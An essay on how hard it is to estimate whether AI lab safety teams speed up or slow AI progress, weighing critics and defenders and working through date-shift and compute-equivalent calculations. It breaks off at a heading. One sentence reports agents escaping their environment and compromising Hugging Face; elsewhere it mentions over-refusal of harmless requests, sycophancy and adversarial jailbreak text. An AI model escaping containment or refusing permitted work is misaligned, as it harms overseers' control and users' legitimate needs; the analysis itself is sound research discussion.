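# Why the net effect of safety teams on AI progress is so hard to estimate

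## The dispute over lab safety teams and the pace of AI

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models, employ safety teams whose stated job is to make the company's systems safe. These teams study how models behave, train them to refuse harmful requests, test them for dangerous abilities, and build filters and monitors for models in use. The same companies are competing to build more powerful systems, and people who worry about AI disagree over whether safety teams slow that race or speed it up.

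In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If OpenAI had had the same money and chips but had never employed a safety researcher, the announcement might have come earlier, later or on the same day. Nobody can rerun history to find out, but engineers weighing job offers from AI companies, and the people who advise them, still have to guess.

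### What safety teams work on

A lab makes a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, engineers train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing and code, which gives the network most of its knowledge and raw ability. A freshly pretrained model can continue a document but is poor at following requests, so the lab trains it further on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate the model's outputs, and the lab trains a second model to predict the ratings. The lab then uses those predictions to train the first model to produce outputs that people would rate highly.

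Safety researchers did much of the early work on RLHF, as a way to give machines goals that are hard to write down. Others work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output, or on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. An evaluation might check whether a model could help a novice develop a weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), multiple developers could not confidently rule this out for their new models and released them with additional safeguards.

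Some safety work is hard to distinguish from product design. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) describes his new job helping to write the "constitution" of Anthropic's model Claude, a document that sets out the character and conduct the company wants from it. A well-designed character may make Claude both less dangerous and more appealing to paying customers.

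In AI research, a system's "capability" is what it can do, whether or not its makers or users want it done. A model that can write working code but ignores half of its instructions has the capability but is not much use. Much safety work makes models more reliable while leaving their capabilities roughly unchanged. But a reliable model sells, and a company can spend the revenue on developing a more capable one, so this work can still speed up AI progress indirectly.

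### The charge

The most insistent critics are halt advocates, who want enforceable rules to stop advanced AI development rather than more safety research alongside it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted such rules for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would halt dangerous advances in capability, keep today's safe applications available and stay in force until development can go ahead without risks such as human extinction.

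People can want a halt without opposing safety research. Someone at MIRI said in the discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that the institute's main focus was making a halt more likely, but that it still sponsored some alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The objection is mostly to doing this research inside the companies building the systems.

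*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay of career advice, contains one of the fullest versions of the complaint. It always advises engineers against working at a frontier lab, even if they would do only safety research. Its reason combines two separate accusations, that most safety work at the labs "enables or excuses continued scaling".

"Enables" concerns techniques. The essay's examples include RLHF, a breakthrough for marketable chatbots; interpretability, which could suggest ways to make models more efficient; and evaluations of dangerous abilities, which a lab could use as training targets. Another example is scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI on work that people struggle to check, which the essay describes as relying on AI systems at least as good as human researchers. The examples are not equally strong evidence. RLHF did go into commercial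 chatbots, most famously ChatGPT, though how long others would have taken to do the same is disputed. For interpretability and evaluations, the essay describes possible uses, which are much weaker evidence than documented ones.

"Excuses" concerns reputation. A visible safety team can make a company look more careful than it is. Carlsmith, who joined a lab anyway, lists this among the real downsides, since safety-minded people who join may signal more endorsement than they intend and so promote misplaced trust. That reputation also helps the company hire. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* illustrated this with a parody in which Exxon and Greenpeace belong to one friendly "fossil fuel community" and attend the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might drift into the coal business. When the essay appeared, DeepMind and OpenAI had two of the biggest safety teams and were also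 the two biggest companies doing capability research.

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) raises a similar worry that doesn't depend on borrowed techniques or misplaced trust. Company leaders and policymakers can see some safety problems, which the paper calls legible, and will probably hold a system back until these are solved, but they don't notice the more obscure, illegible ones. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. On this view, even honest and successful safety work can do harm if it removes the last obstacle that decision-makers could see. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the related point that unsafe or uncontrollable systems are hard to use for automated research, so alignment difficulties may be a bottleneck on capabilities, and solving them could speed up development.

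Wei Dai's argument assumes that leaders wait to deploy AI systems until visible problems are solved, but there is reason to doubt that they do. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy regardless, solving visible problems does not bring deployment forward, and it at least makes the system work better. Wei Dai also reports a different reply from Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, that researchers may have to solve the legible problems first to learn how to solve the harder ones.

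### The defence

Defenders of safety teams usually begin with headcount. Suppose the field has ten capability researchers for every safety researcher, and the two groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capability work, the capability workforce would grow by a tenth. Safety work that advances capabilities only as a side effect (a "capability externality") should add much less than that. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that researchers contribute fairly evenly, and they do not. If a single method such as RLHF changed the course of the industry, the number of people who worked on it is a poor guide to its effect.

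The net effect also depends on what would have happened without the team or person, and frontier labs usually fill vacancies. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described former colleagues who feel caught between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place, and continuing, which would risk taking part in enormous harm. Benton left to join METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, so the account does not defend a current employer.

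Safety concerns also sometimes slow a lab down. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zarkesh (2026) writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic has delayed its next frontier pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capability researchers into safety. Executives make decisions like these, and a company with no safety team might still have paused after its software broke into another firm. A delay can be credited to a safety team only to the extent that the team made it more likely or longer.

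Carlsmith concedes more than most defenders do. He agrees that Anthropic plays some part in worsening the race and shortening timelines, and that its researchers have meaningfully accelerated capabilities in the past, citing the early GPT work of Dario Amodei, now its chief executive. He still thinks the company is good for the world in expectation, though he is less confident than he would like. He argues that a frontier lab is better placed than outsiders to study frightening behaviour in the newest models, share the evidence, set an example of careful practice and support regulation with authority.

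In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. He reports that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some such practice, and that rival companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates cited it when turning them down. This works best for the leading company, but Amodei writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which he calls a real tension that Anthropic has navigated imperfectly.

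Amodei's recruitment story is good evidence for both sides. It shows careful practices spreading through competition for talent, as defenders of safety teams say they do. It also shows a reputation for safety drawing people into a company that builds frontier models, which is almost exactly what halt advocates complain about. Amodei does not say how many of those recruits went on to do capability work, and the size of the effect depends on that number.

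Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving in 2026, believes that the company has significantly accelerated the AI race, partly by putting competitive pressure on OpenAI and Google. Zarkesh argues that employees who believe their company is more careful than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes each compromise easier to justify. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see accelerating it as desirable, which Zarkesh thinks was a mistake.

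These judgements are about a whole company, so they don't measure the effect of its safety team. A world where Anthropic has no safety researchers is different from one where Anthropic doesn't exist, in which its competitors would be different and all its staff would work elsewhere. Carlsmith separates the company's effect from the individual's when he argues that a person can do good at an institution that does harm on balance. But if a lab could not have raised its money or hired its engineers without a reputation for safety, part of what the lab did should be attributed to its safety team.

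### How a team can change the pace

A safety team can move the arrival date of a given level of AI by four main routes:

- **Techniques:** the team develops a method that makes models more capable, or useful enough to pay for the next ones.
- **Ideas:** capability researchers pick up the team's findings, for example about how networks work inside, and build better models with them.
- **People:** the team's presence attracts staff to the company, and researchers move between safety and capability work.
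- **Delays:** the team's tests and warnings lead the company to postpone a training run or a release.

Safety teams' techniques and ideas mostly speed up AI progress. Delays slow it, but a team may shorten a delay by solving the problem that everyone was waiting on. Staffing can have either effect. An engineer who joins a lab because of its safety record and ends up training larger models speeds up progress, while Anthropic's transfer of capability researchers into safety should slow it.

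Safety work at one lab can also affect other labs. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* describes three ways a lab's safety research may be beneficial: it may be used in the lab's own models, inform its deployment decisions or, if the lab publishes it, help every other frontier lab. The research's side effects can spread in the same ways.

### Pace and risk

A safety team's effect on the pace of AI doesn't determine its effect on risk. A team might invent a training method that makes models both easier to control and easier to sell, so that a given level of AI arrives a month earlier but is less dangerous. Or it might persuade a cautious lab to wait while a careless rival takes the lead, in which case AI would arrive slightly later but from a less careful developer. Amodei rejects a halt for a similar reason, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, although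 he does want the field to slow down.

Slowing down has drawbacks and benefits even without a rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the main benefit. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers can use the systems at each level of capability for only half as long before stronger ones replace them, so they will have made less progress on safety when the next level arrives.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a risk of slowing down, using a mathematical model of a lab whose AI systems help develop their successors. In the model, the danger from a system at a given capability level builds up each month it is in use. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers this danger at every later level. At full speed, the lab puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. A slower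 lab reaches each level with more safety knowledge but spends more months exposed to the danger there.

The danger built up at one level is the monthly danger multiplied by the number of months spent there. If the lab runs at half speed, 18 months become 36 and the time at each level doubles, so this kind of danger falls only if the extra knowledge cuts the monthly figure by more than half. Whether it would depends on how productive safety research is, which halt advocates and defenders disagree about.

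It also explains why agreement about pace would not end the argument. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* starts from the premise that no lab is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment. If that is right, safety work at the labs provides almost no protection, and bringing powerful AI forward by even a day is almost entirely harmful. Carlsmith also believes that no company has an adequate plan, and he puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. But he thinks that technical safety research can still improve the odds, and that a slowdown would be worth much less without it, since much of the extra time would be for doing that research. Someone who shares that view could accept that a safety team had brought advanced AI forward by a month and still want the team to exist.

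## Stating what is to be estimated

Two people can agree that a safety team "brought advanced AI forward by a month" and mean different things. The figure can't be right or wrong until the person giving it says whose work it covers, what they are comparing that work with, which AI milestone they mean and what unit they are using.

### Whose work

An estimate can cover one researcher, a team, a technique such as RLHF, or all safety research. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture argues that if every alignment researcher excused a slight acceleration of AI because it was slight, the accelerations "would quickly add up". This is a reason to estimate the effect of all safety research together.

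The effects of individual researchers rarely sum to the effect of their team. Suppose two researchers at a lab are both about to discover the same technique. If one were absent, the other would find it that week, so each has almost no effect alone. If both were absent, the lab might wait another six months. If the technique instead requires both researchers, losing either one delays it by the full six months, and adding their separate effects counts the same delay twice. An engineer weighing a job offer therefore needs an estimate for one person, while someone who wants labs to close their safety teams needs one for a whole team.

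Even "all safety research" is vague. In the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, one commenter estimated that 1 or 10 percent of AI researchers work on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad), depending on how broadly one defines the work.

### Compared with what

One can compare a lab that has a safety team with the same lab without one. The team's members would otherwise have done something else, so one can also compare their work with the safety research they might have done outside the lab, or with capability research by the same people.

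Whether a safety team speeds up or slows down AI can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team's side effects bring a milestone forward by 5 days compared with having no team. The same people would have brought it forward by 40 days as capability researchers, or by 3 days as safety researchers at a university. The team has then slowed AI by 35 days compared with capability work, but sped it up by 2 days compared with university research. A critic who says the team speeds up AI and a defender who says it slows AI down could both be right if they are using different comparisons.

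"No team" also has to be defined. Without a safety team, a lab would probably spend the team's salaries and chips on capability research, so having the team uses up resources that would otherwise speed up AI. This comparison holds the lab's budget and staff fixed, which makes the calculation easier but ignores any money and recruits that a reputation for safety brings in. For the dispute over whether labs should have these teams, the fairest comparison is with the lab as it would have been without one, including any difference in budget and staff.

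### Which milestone

The same decision can move one milestone by weeks and another by days. Anthropic's recent delay to its next pretraining run was to last at least six weeks, and it could push back that model by about as long. But in modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

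Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop later ones. Lifland projects that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For both figures, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Quoting "two months" without naming the milestone could therefore understate the delay to white-collar automation by roughly half.

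A milestone should also describe what AI can do rather than which products people buy. RLHF may have sped up the arrival of the first hugely popular chatbot more than the arrival of AI that can conduct its own research, because a popular chatbot has to be pleasant to use. The full automation of AI research is a good milestone for this dispute, since many of the worst fears concern what happens after it.

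### Why days

The most useful unit is the date shift, the number of days by which the milestone arrives earlier or later. In the discussion of Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), one critic argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it must have made no difference. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering. A date shift measures the "sooner" part. It also puts accelerations and delays on one scale. If a team's techniques bring a milestone forward by five days and its warnings delay it by two, the net effect is that the milestone arrives three days earlier.

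An effect measured in money is harder to interpret. Another critic in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT added about $10 billion to investment in AI, which Christiano thought far too high. The critic was counting $200–500 billion a year as AI investment, mostly spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. On that definition the increase was 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. They still had to convert the increase into time, and how much a dollar speeds up progress depends on what it is spent on. The critic roughly guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications does a tenth as much to hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, as a dollar spent on research aimed directly at AGI.

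Citations are an even worse measure. They record what researchers read and acknowledge, so they miss techniques that labs keep secret. They also don't measure how much a paper sped up progress, since a famous paper may have come out only a week before a rival's with the same result.

A single figure in days can hide a lot of uncertainty. If a technique has a one-in-ten chance of bringing a milestone forward by 100 days and otherwise does nothing, its median shift is zero days and its average shift is ten. The AI Futures Project's figures are medians of wide distributions. The average is more informative for rare but large effects, which are much of what critics worry about.

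### Gains in level and gains in rate

A safety team can move the field ahead once or make it permanently faster. Ord draws this distinction for humanity's whole future in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, and it also applies to AI. An "advancement" shifts the entire future trajectory earlier by a fixed amount of time. A "speed-up" compresses the trajectory, so that society does in 100 years what would have taken 101.

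A one-time advance of 10 days brings every later milestone forward by 10 days. A lasting speed-up of 1 percent has a larger effect on more distant milestones, bringing one that is 1,000 days away forward by about 10 days and one that is 3,000 days away forward by about 30.

Most of what a safety team contributes probably speeds up the field only for a while. Suppose its work makes the whole field 2 percent faster for half a year. On each of those 183 days, the field does 1.02 days' worth of ordinary progress, so the total gain is

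0.02 × 183 ≈ 3.7 days.

The field then returns to its old speed, but it stays 3.7 days ahead. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) describes the same pattern for progress in general: a burst of faster progress may be temporary, but the lead it creates should last. If the 2 percent speedup had lasted five years, the lead would have been about 37 days. So an estimate of how much a team speeds up the field is of little use without an estimate of how long the speedup lasts.

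Permanent speed-ups are also rarer than they look. Ord points out that if a speed-up was bound to happen eventually, causing it now only brings it forward, so the result is an advancement.

Something similar happens to individual techniques. Suppose a safety team finds a training method worth 60 days of ordinary progress, others would have found it six months later, and the milestone is three years away. For those six months, models are 60 days ahead of where they would have been. After that, others would have had the method anyway, so the direct gain disappears well before the milestone.

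The lasting gain comes only from what people did with the head start. Better models may have attracted more investment and taught engineers things they would otherwise have learned later, and researchers who would have spent months looking for the method could work on something else. If all of this made the field 2 percent faster during those six months, the milestone would arrive 3.7 days early instead of 60. Conjecture doubts that others would catch up so reliably, because it thinks research markets are inefficient. If rediscovery took longer, the lasting gain would be larger, and if nobody else found the method before the milestone, much of the direct gain could remain too.

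### Do small gains compound?

Conjecture had another reason for thinking that small accelerations are dangerous. It argued that progress often looks exponential for a long time, and that moving an exponential up "even a little, early on" can have large consequences later. Its graph showed two rising curves, and a slight early increase on one of them brought the first "lethal" AGI much closer.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind, objected in the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that the increase in the graph was enormous, equal to between a third and a half of all the time left before catastrophe. He thought a researcher would need something like a training method that achieved the performance of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, with only the computing power used for its much weaker predecessor, GPT-2, to have an effect that large. Another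 commenter noted that a jump that brings AGI in 10 years instead of 15 contains five years of progress.

Conjecture answered that the graph only illustrated compounding. In its example, a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of AI investment today, that sum grows by 20 percent a year, and the difference after ten years is far more than $2 billion. Shah replied that if capability grows exponentially (dC/dt = kC), thinking about compounding adds nothing, and one only has to estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same advance.

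The derivation is short. C is the level of capability, t is time and k is a constant growth rate. Starting from a level C₀, the equation gives

C(t) = C₀e^(kt).

Now let a team make an advance that the field would otherwise have needed n days to make. The starting level jumps from C₀ to C₀e^(kn), and from then on

C*(t) = C₀e^(kn) × e^(kt) = C₀e^(k(t + n)) = C(t + n).

The new curve is the old curve moved n days to the left. If the field would have reached a milestone M on day T = ln(M/C₀)/k, it now gets there on day T − n. The shift is the same size whether the milestone is one year away or twenty.

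Conjecture's money example gives the same result. Suppose total investment is $100 billion, growing by 20 percent a year, and the discovery raises it to $102 billion, which puts it about 40 days ahead. Ten years later, the totals are $619.2 billion without the discovery and $631.6 billion with it. The gap has grown from $2 billion to $12.4 billion, as Conjecture expected, but investment now grows by that much in about 40 days.

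So the date shift doesn't compound, even though the gap in capability does. Conjecture's warning that a slight increase now could bring catastrophe significantly earlier was about dates, and Shah was right about the dates. When Shah asked for equations and numbers, Conjecture replied that more of them would not be a good use of its time, because nobody had a detailed enough model of progress. That may be true of AI progress in general, but the claim under discussion was about exponentials, which are easy to calculate.

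There is also a little evidence on whether real technologies behave this way. A commenter from AI Impacts, a research group, described unpublished data on AI and other technologies in which a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of later progress, as Shah's equation predicts. But the dataset was small, the group had not done rigorous statistics, and most of the trends were already roughly exponential.

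### When AI speeds up AI research

Shah's equation assumes a constant growth rate, which may describe AI poorly from now on. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer of that year. If better AI does more of the research, the growth rate itself rises with capability. In its simplest form, this is called hyperbolic growth. One commenter on Conjecture's essay suggested that early gains might compound into larger date shifts under this kind of growth.

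If the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability, getting from one level to a higher one takes the same time whenever the field starts. A field that reaches the first level n days early therefore reaches every later level n days early.

In the table below, the first doubling of capability takes 400 days, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and a safety team's work puts the field 10 days ahead at the start.

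| Doubling | Days it takes | Finished on day, without the lead | Finished on day, with the lead | Ten days as a share of this doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 390 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 200 | 600 | 590 | 5% |
| 3 | 100 | 700 | 690 | 10% |
| 4 | 50 | 750 | 740 | 20% |
| 5 | 25 | 775 | 765 | 40% |
| 6 | 12.5 | 787.5 | 777.5 | 80% |

The lead is always 10 days, but labs make more and more progress in that time. Near the end, a lab 10 days ahead of a rival has systems almost twice as capable. This could greatly affect the balance of power between labs, even though it doesn't change the date shift.

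An improvement is also worth fewer days as growth speeds up. In this example, a technique that makes AI 2 percent more capable is worth about 16 days at the start, when progress is slow, and about 1 day after four doublings. Conjecture's intuition that early gains matter more is correct in this sense. But the 16 days already include the benefit of being early, so multiplying them again for compounding would count that benefit twice.

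Lasting changes in rate have a different effect, because they keep adding days. Gould and Bostock (2026) studied Amodei's proposed waiting period in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model, in which AI speeds up AI research. A 14-day wait before using each new model for research delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Both delays are longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with every model, but they are still fairly short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

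The n-day rule fails when growth also depends on the calendar, for instance because investors increase their spending every year regardless of what AI can do. A 10-day lead today is a certain percentage lead in capability. If outside investment doubles the growth rate by the time of the milestone, the field covers that percentage in 5 days, so the milestone arrives only 5 days early. If an investment boom ends and the growth rate halves instead, the milestone arrives 20 days early. A small early gain can therefore become a larger date shift, but the slowdown causes this, not compounding.

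The rule also assumes that everything AI progress depends on has moved forward together. Forethought notes that when only some areas advance, the others may hold them back. Christiano considered it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would shorten the overall timeline by only half a year, because increasing investment, improving chips and training new researchers also take time.

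## Measuring how much safety work adds to capability

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to check solutions to maths problems. Developers had usually trained such checkers only on whether each final answer was right, but Lightman's team had people mark every step of the reasoning, a method called process supervision. Safety researchers want to supervise how an AI system gets its results because it can get a good result by bad means. But process supervision also made the system noticeably better at maths, so we can't tell from the label "safety work" how much it sped up AI.

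*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes "safety by association", the field's tendency to treat anything published by safety teams and famous safety researchers as safety work, even if a paper is "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capability paper. Estimating a team's effect on AI progress therefore requires measuring what its work does to models.

### Capability externalities

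*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) illustrates capability externalities with two ways of raising a model's score on a safety test. One method raises the score without changing the model's general abilities. The other improves those general abilities, which raises the safety score too. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't consider the second method always harmful, because a more capable model may avoid some accidents, though it can also do more damage if someone misuses it.

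Some safety goals make these side effects likely. Training a model on people's preferences about its summaries, answers and code tends to make it more capable, because people prefer smarter models. Truthfulness depends partly on accuracy, which capability researchers already work on. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore suggest that safety researchers concentrate on honesty and on calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

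They also propose that anyone presenting a safety method report how much it improves the safety measure and how much it improves general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images. Their example is anomaly detection, the task of noticing unusual inputs. More accurate image classifiers are usually better at it, but some methods improve detection without making the classifier more accurate.

Some researchers argue that they need more capable models to study the dangers of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems can be studied without such models, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway.

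Reporting both results would help with the estimate, but Hendrycks and Mazeika mainly want a better balance between safety and capability, and a method with an excellent balance can still speed up AI a lot. Suppose one method doubles a safety score and makes training 10 percent more efficient, while another raises the score by 5 percent and efficiency by 1 percent. The first has the better ratio of safety to capability, but it adds ten times as much capability.

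### Which safety tests track capability

Ren and colleagues examined whether common safety tests measure anything distinct from general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths, and put all the tests on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

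Next, they compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68, so a safety test that correlates this strongly with capability is hard to tell apart from a capability test. In the table, a higher test score always means a safer model.

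| Safety test | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in scalable oversight research) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that people would like | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
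| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text that tricks models into harmful answers | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the tests in the study tracked capability closely, and intuition was a poor guide to which ones would. For example, one common measure of calibration had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another had a correlation of only 0.20.

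Later studies suggest that capability is still close to a single quantity but safety is not. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), one factor explains 79 percent of the variation in frontier models' scores. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety tests in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* and found that one factor explained only 47 percent. They needed three factors, which they interpreted as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

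Scores on tests of how models behave, rather than what they know, are mostly only weakly linked to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined AI agents are to do dangerous things, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 had a slightly worse harm score than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

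Correlations from a few models can mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognised harmless records of AI agents' actions as harmless. In the first nine models, this ability had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but with twenty models the correlation was only 0.16.

Even a reliable correlation would not show that safety work had made models more capable. The models in these studies differ in size, training data and developer, and much of the pattern comes from training compute, the total computing power used to train a model. In Ren and colleagues' data, compute had a correlation of 0.80 with MT-Bench and 0.83 with TruthfulQA, about the same as the capability score had. A lab that trains a larger model will tend to get better results on these tests even if it does no safety work.

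Critics of safety teams claim that safety work raises capability. Testing this requires comparing the same model with and without a safety technique, since a correlation between capability and safety scores could instead mean that capability raises the scores. For example, TruthfulQA scores correlate highly with capability, but a team could raise a model's score by teaching it a list of common misconceptions, which would add almost nothing to its general ability.

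### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) express the benefit of a technique in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They compare a model's score on a task before and after adding the technique. If the original model would have needed five times as much training compute to reach the improved score, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

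For process supervision, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 8. The method raised accuracy on a maths test by about 8 percentage points. A model pretrained with roughly 200 times as much compute, but without the method, scored 20 points higher than the smaller model. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, 8 points are worth

200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

Most of the surveyed techniques had gains above 5, and adding one usually took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the original model. But the gains applied to particular tasks, and a technique's inventors may have chosen tasks that showed it at its best.

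### From compute to days

The next step is to ask how long the field would ordinarily take to make the same gain. If the field doubles its efficiency at regular intervals, the answer is

days = doubling time × log₂(gain).

The logarithm counts the doublings in the gain. A gain of 2 is one doubling, and a gain of 8 is three. A 10 percent improvement, or a gain of 1.1, is about 0.14 of a doubling. With a doubling time of eight months, or about 243 days, it is worth

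243 × log₂(1.1) ≈ 33 days.

This is how long better algorithms and data alone would have taken to deliver the improvement. The improvement brings a milestone forward by less than that, because labs also keep adding computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Efficiency that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold a year. Together they multiply "effective compute" by about 14 a year, so it doubles in a little over three months. A 10 percent gain then brings a milestone forward by about 13 days, provided that nobody else would have found the technique before then. *From AGI to ASI* puts the growth of effective compute at a deliberately conservative tenfold a year, which would make the shift 15 days.

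The usual doubling time in these discussions has been eight months, which comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the result more exactly as 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes similar estimates, including Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year, or a doubling every six months.

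Some recent estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho puts the current rate at around tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate, although the median trend in its data is 16-fold.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Doubling time | Value of a 10% gain in algorithmic progress | Milestone shift if compute also grows fivefold a year |
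| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 study | 8.4 months | 35 days | 13 days |
| Amodei's 2025 guess, fourfold a year | 6 months | 25 days | 12 days |
| Ho's 2026 best guess, tenfold a year | 3.6 months | 15 days | 9 days |
| MIRI's high estimate, 60-fold a year | 2 months | 9 days | 6 days |

Here too, a technique is worth fewer days of progress when the field is moving faster. MIRI's figure is probably too high for this purpose, because it measures how quickly old capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. A small model can often catch up by being trained on a larger model's answers, but this doesn't help anyone build a model better than the best existing one.

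### Where efficiency gains come from

These calculations assume that researchers keep finding better methods at a steady rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing improvements from a small modern language model and measuring how much extra compute it needed. Most individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Starting from an LSTM, an older type of network, all the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7. A safety team's techniques could overlap in the same way, so combining separate estimates would probably overstate the total.

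The switch from LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's language models, seems to matter far more in large models than in small ones. So does a better division of compute between model size and the amount of training data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that these two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct. Ho points out that they extrapolated from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude, and he thinks better training data also explains much of the progress.

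*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes frontier progress mostly to scale. Over the period it covers, the compute behind frontier models grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across developers made training only 7.5 times as efficient. The compute developers needed to reach the same capability differed by up to a factor of 61, so a single doubling time for the whole field is a rough average.

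If labs got much of their measured progress by using a few old ideas at larger scale, new ideas are scarcer than the eight-month figure suggests. Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold for small models in ten years. At that pace, a 10 percent gain is worth about 116 days of algorithmic progress.

This dispute has less effect on estimates of when a milestone will be reached. With compute growing fivefold a year, a 10 percent gain shifts the date by about 13 days if algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, and by about 22 days if all the progress comes from compute.

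A larger problem is that most of these estimates concern pretraining, while safety teams do much of their work after it. Gundlach and colleagues note that training a model to follow instructions or a written set of principles makes it more useful without making pretraining more efficient.

### The case of InstructGPT

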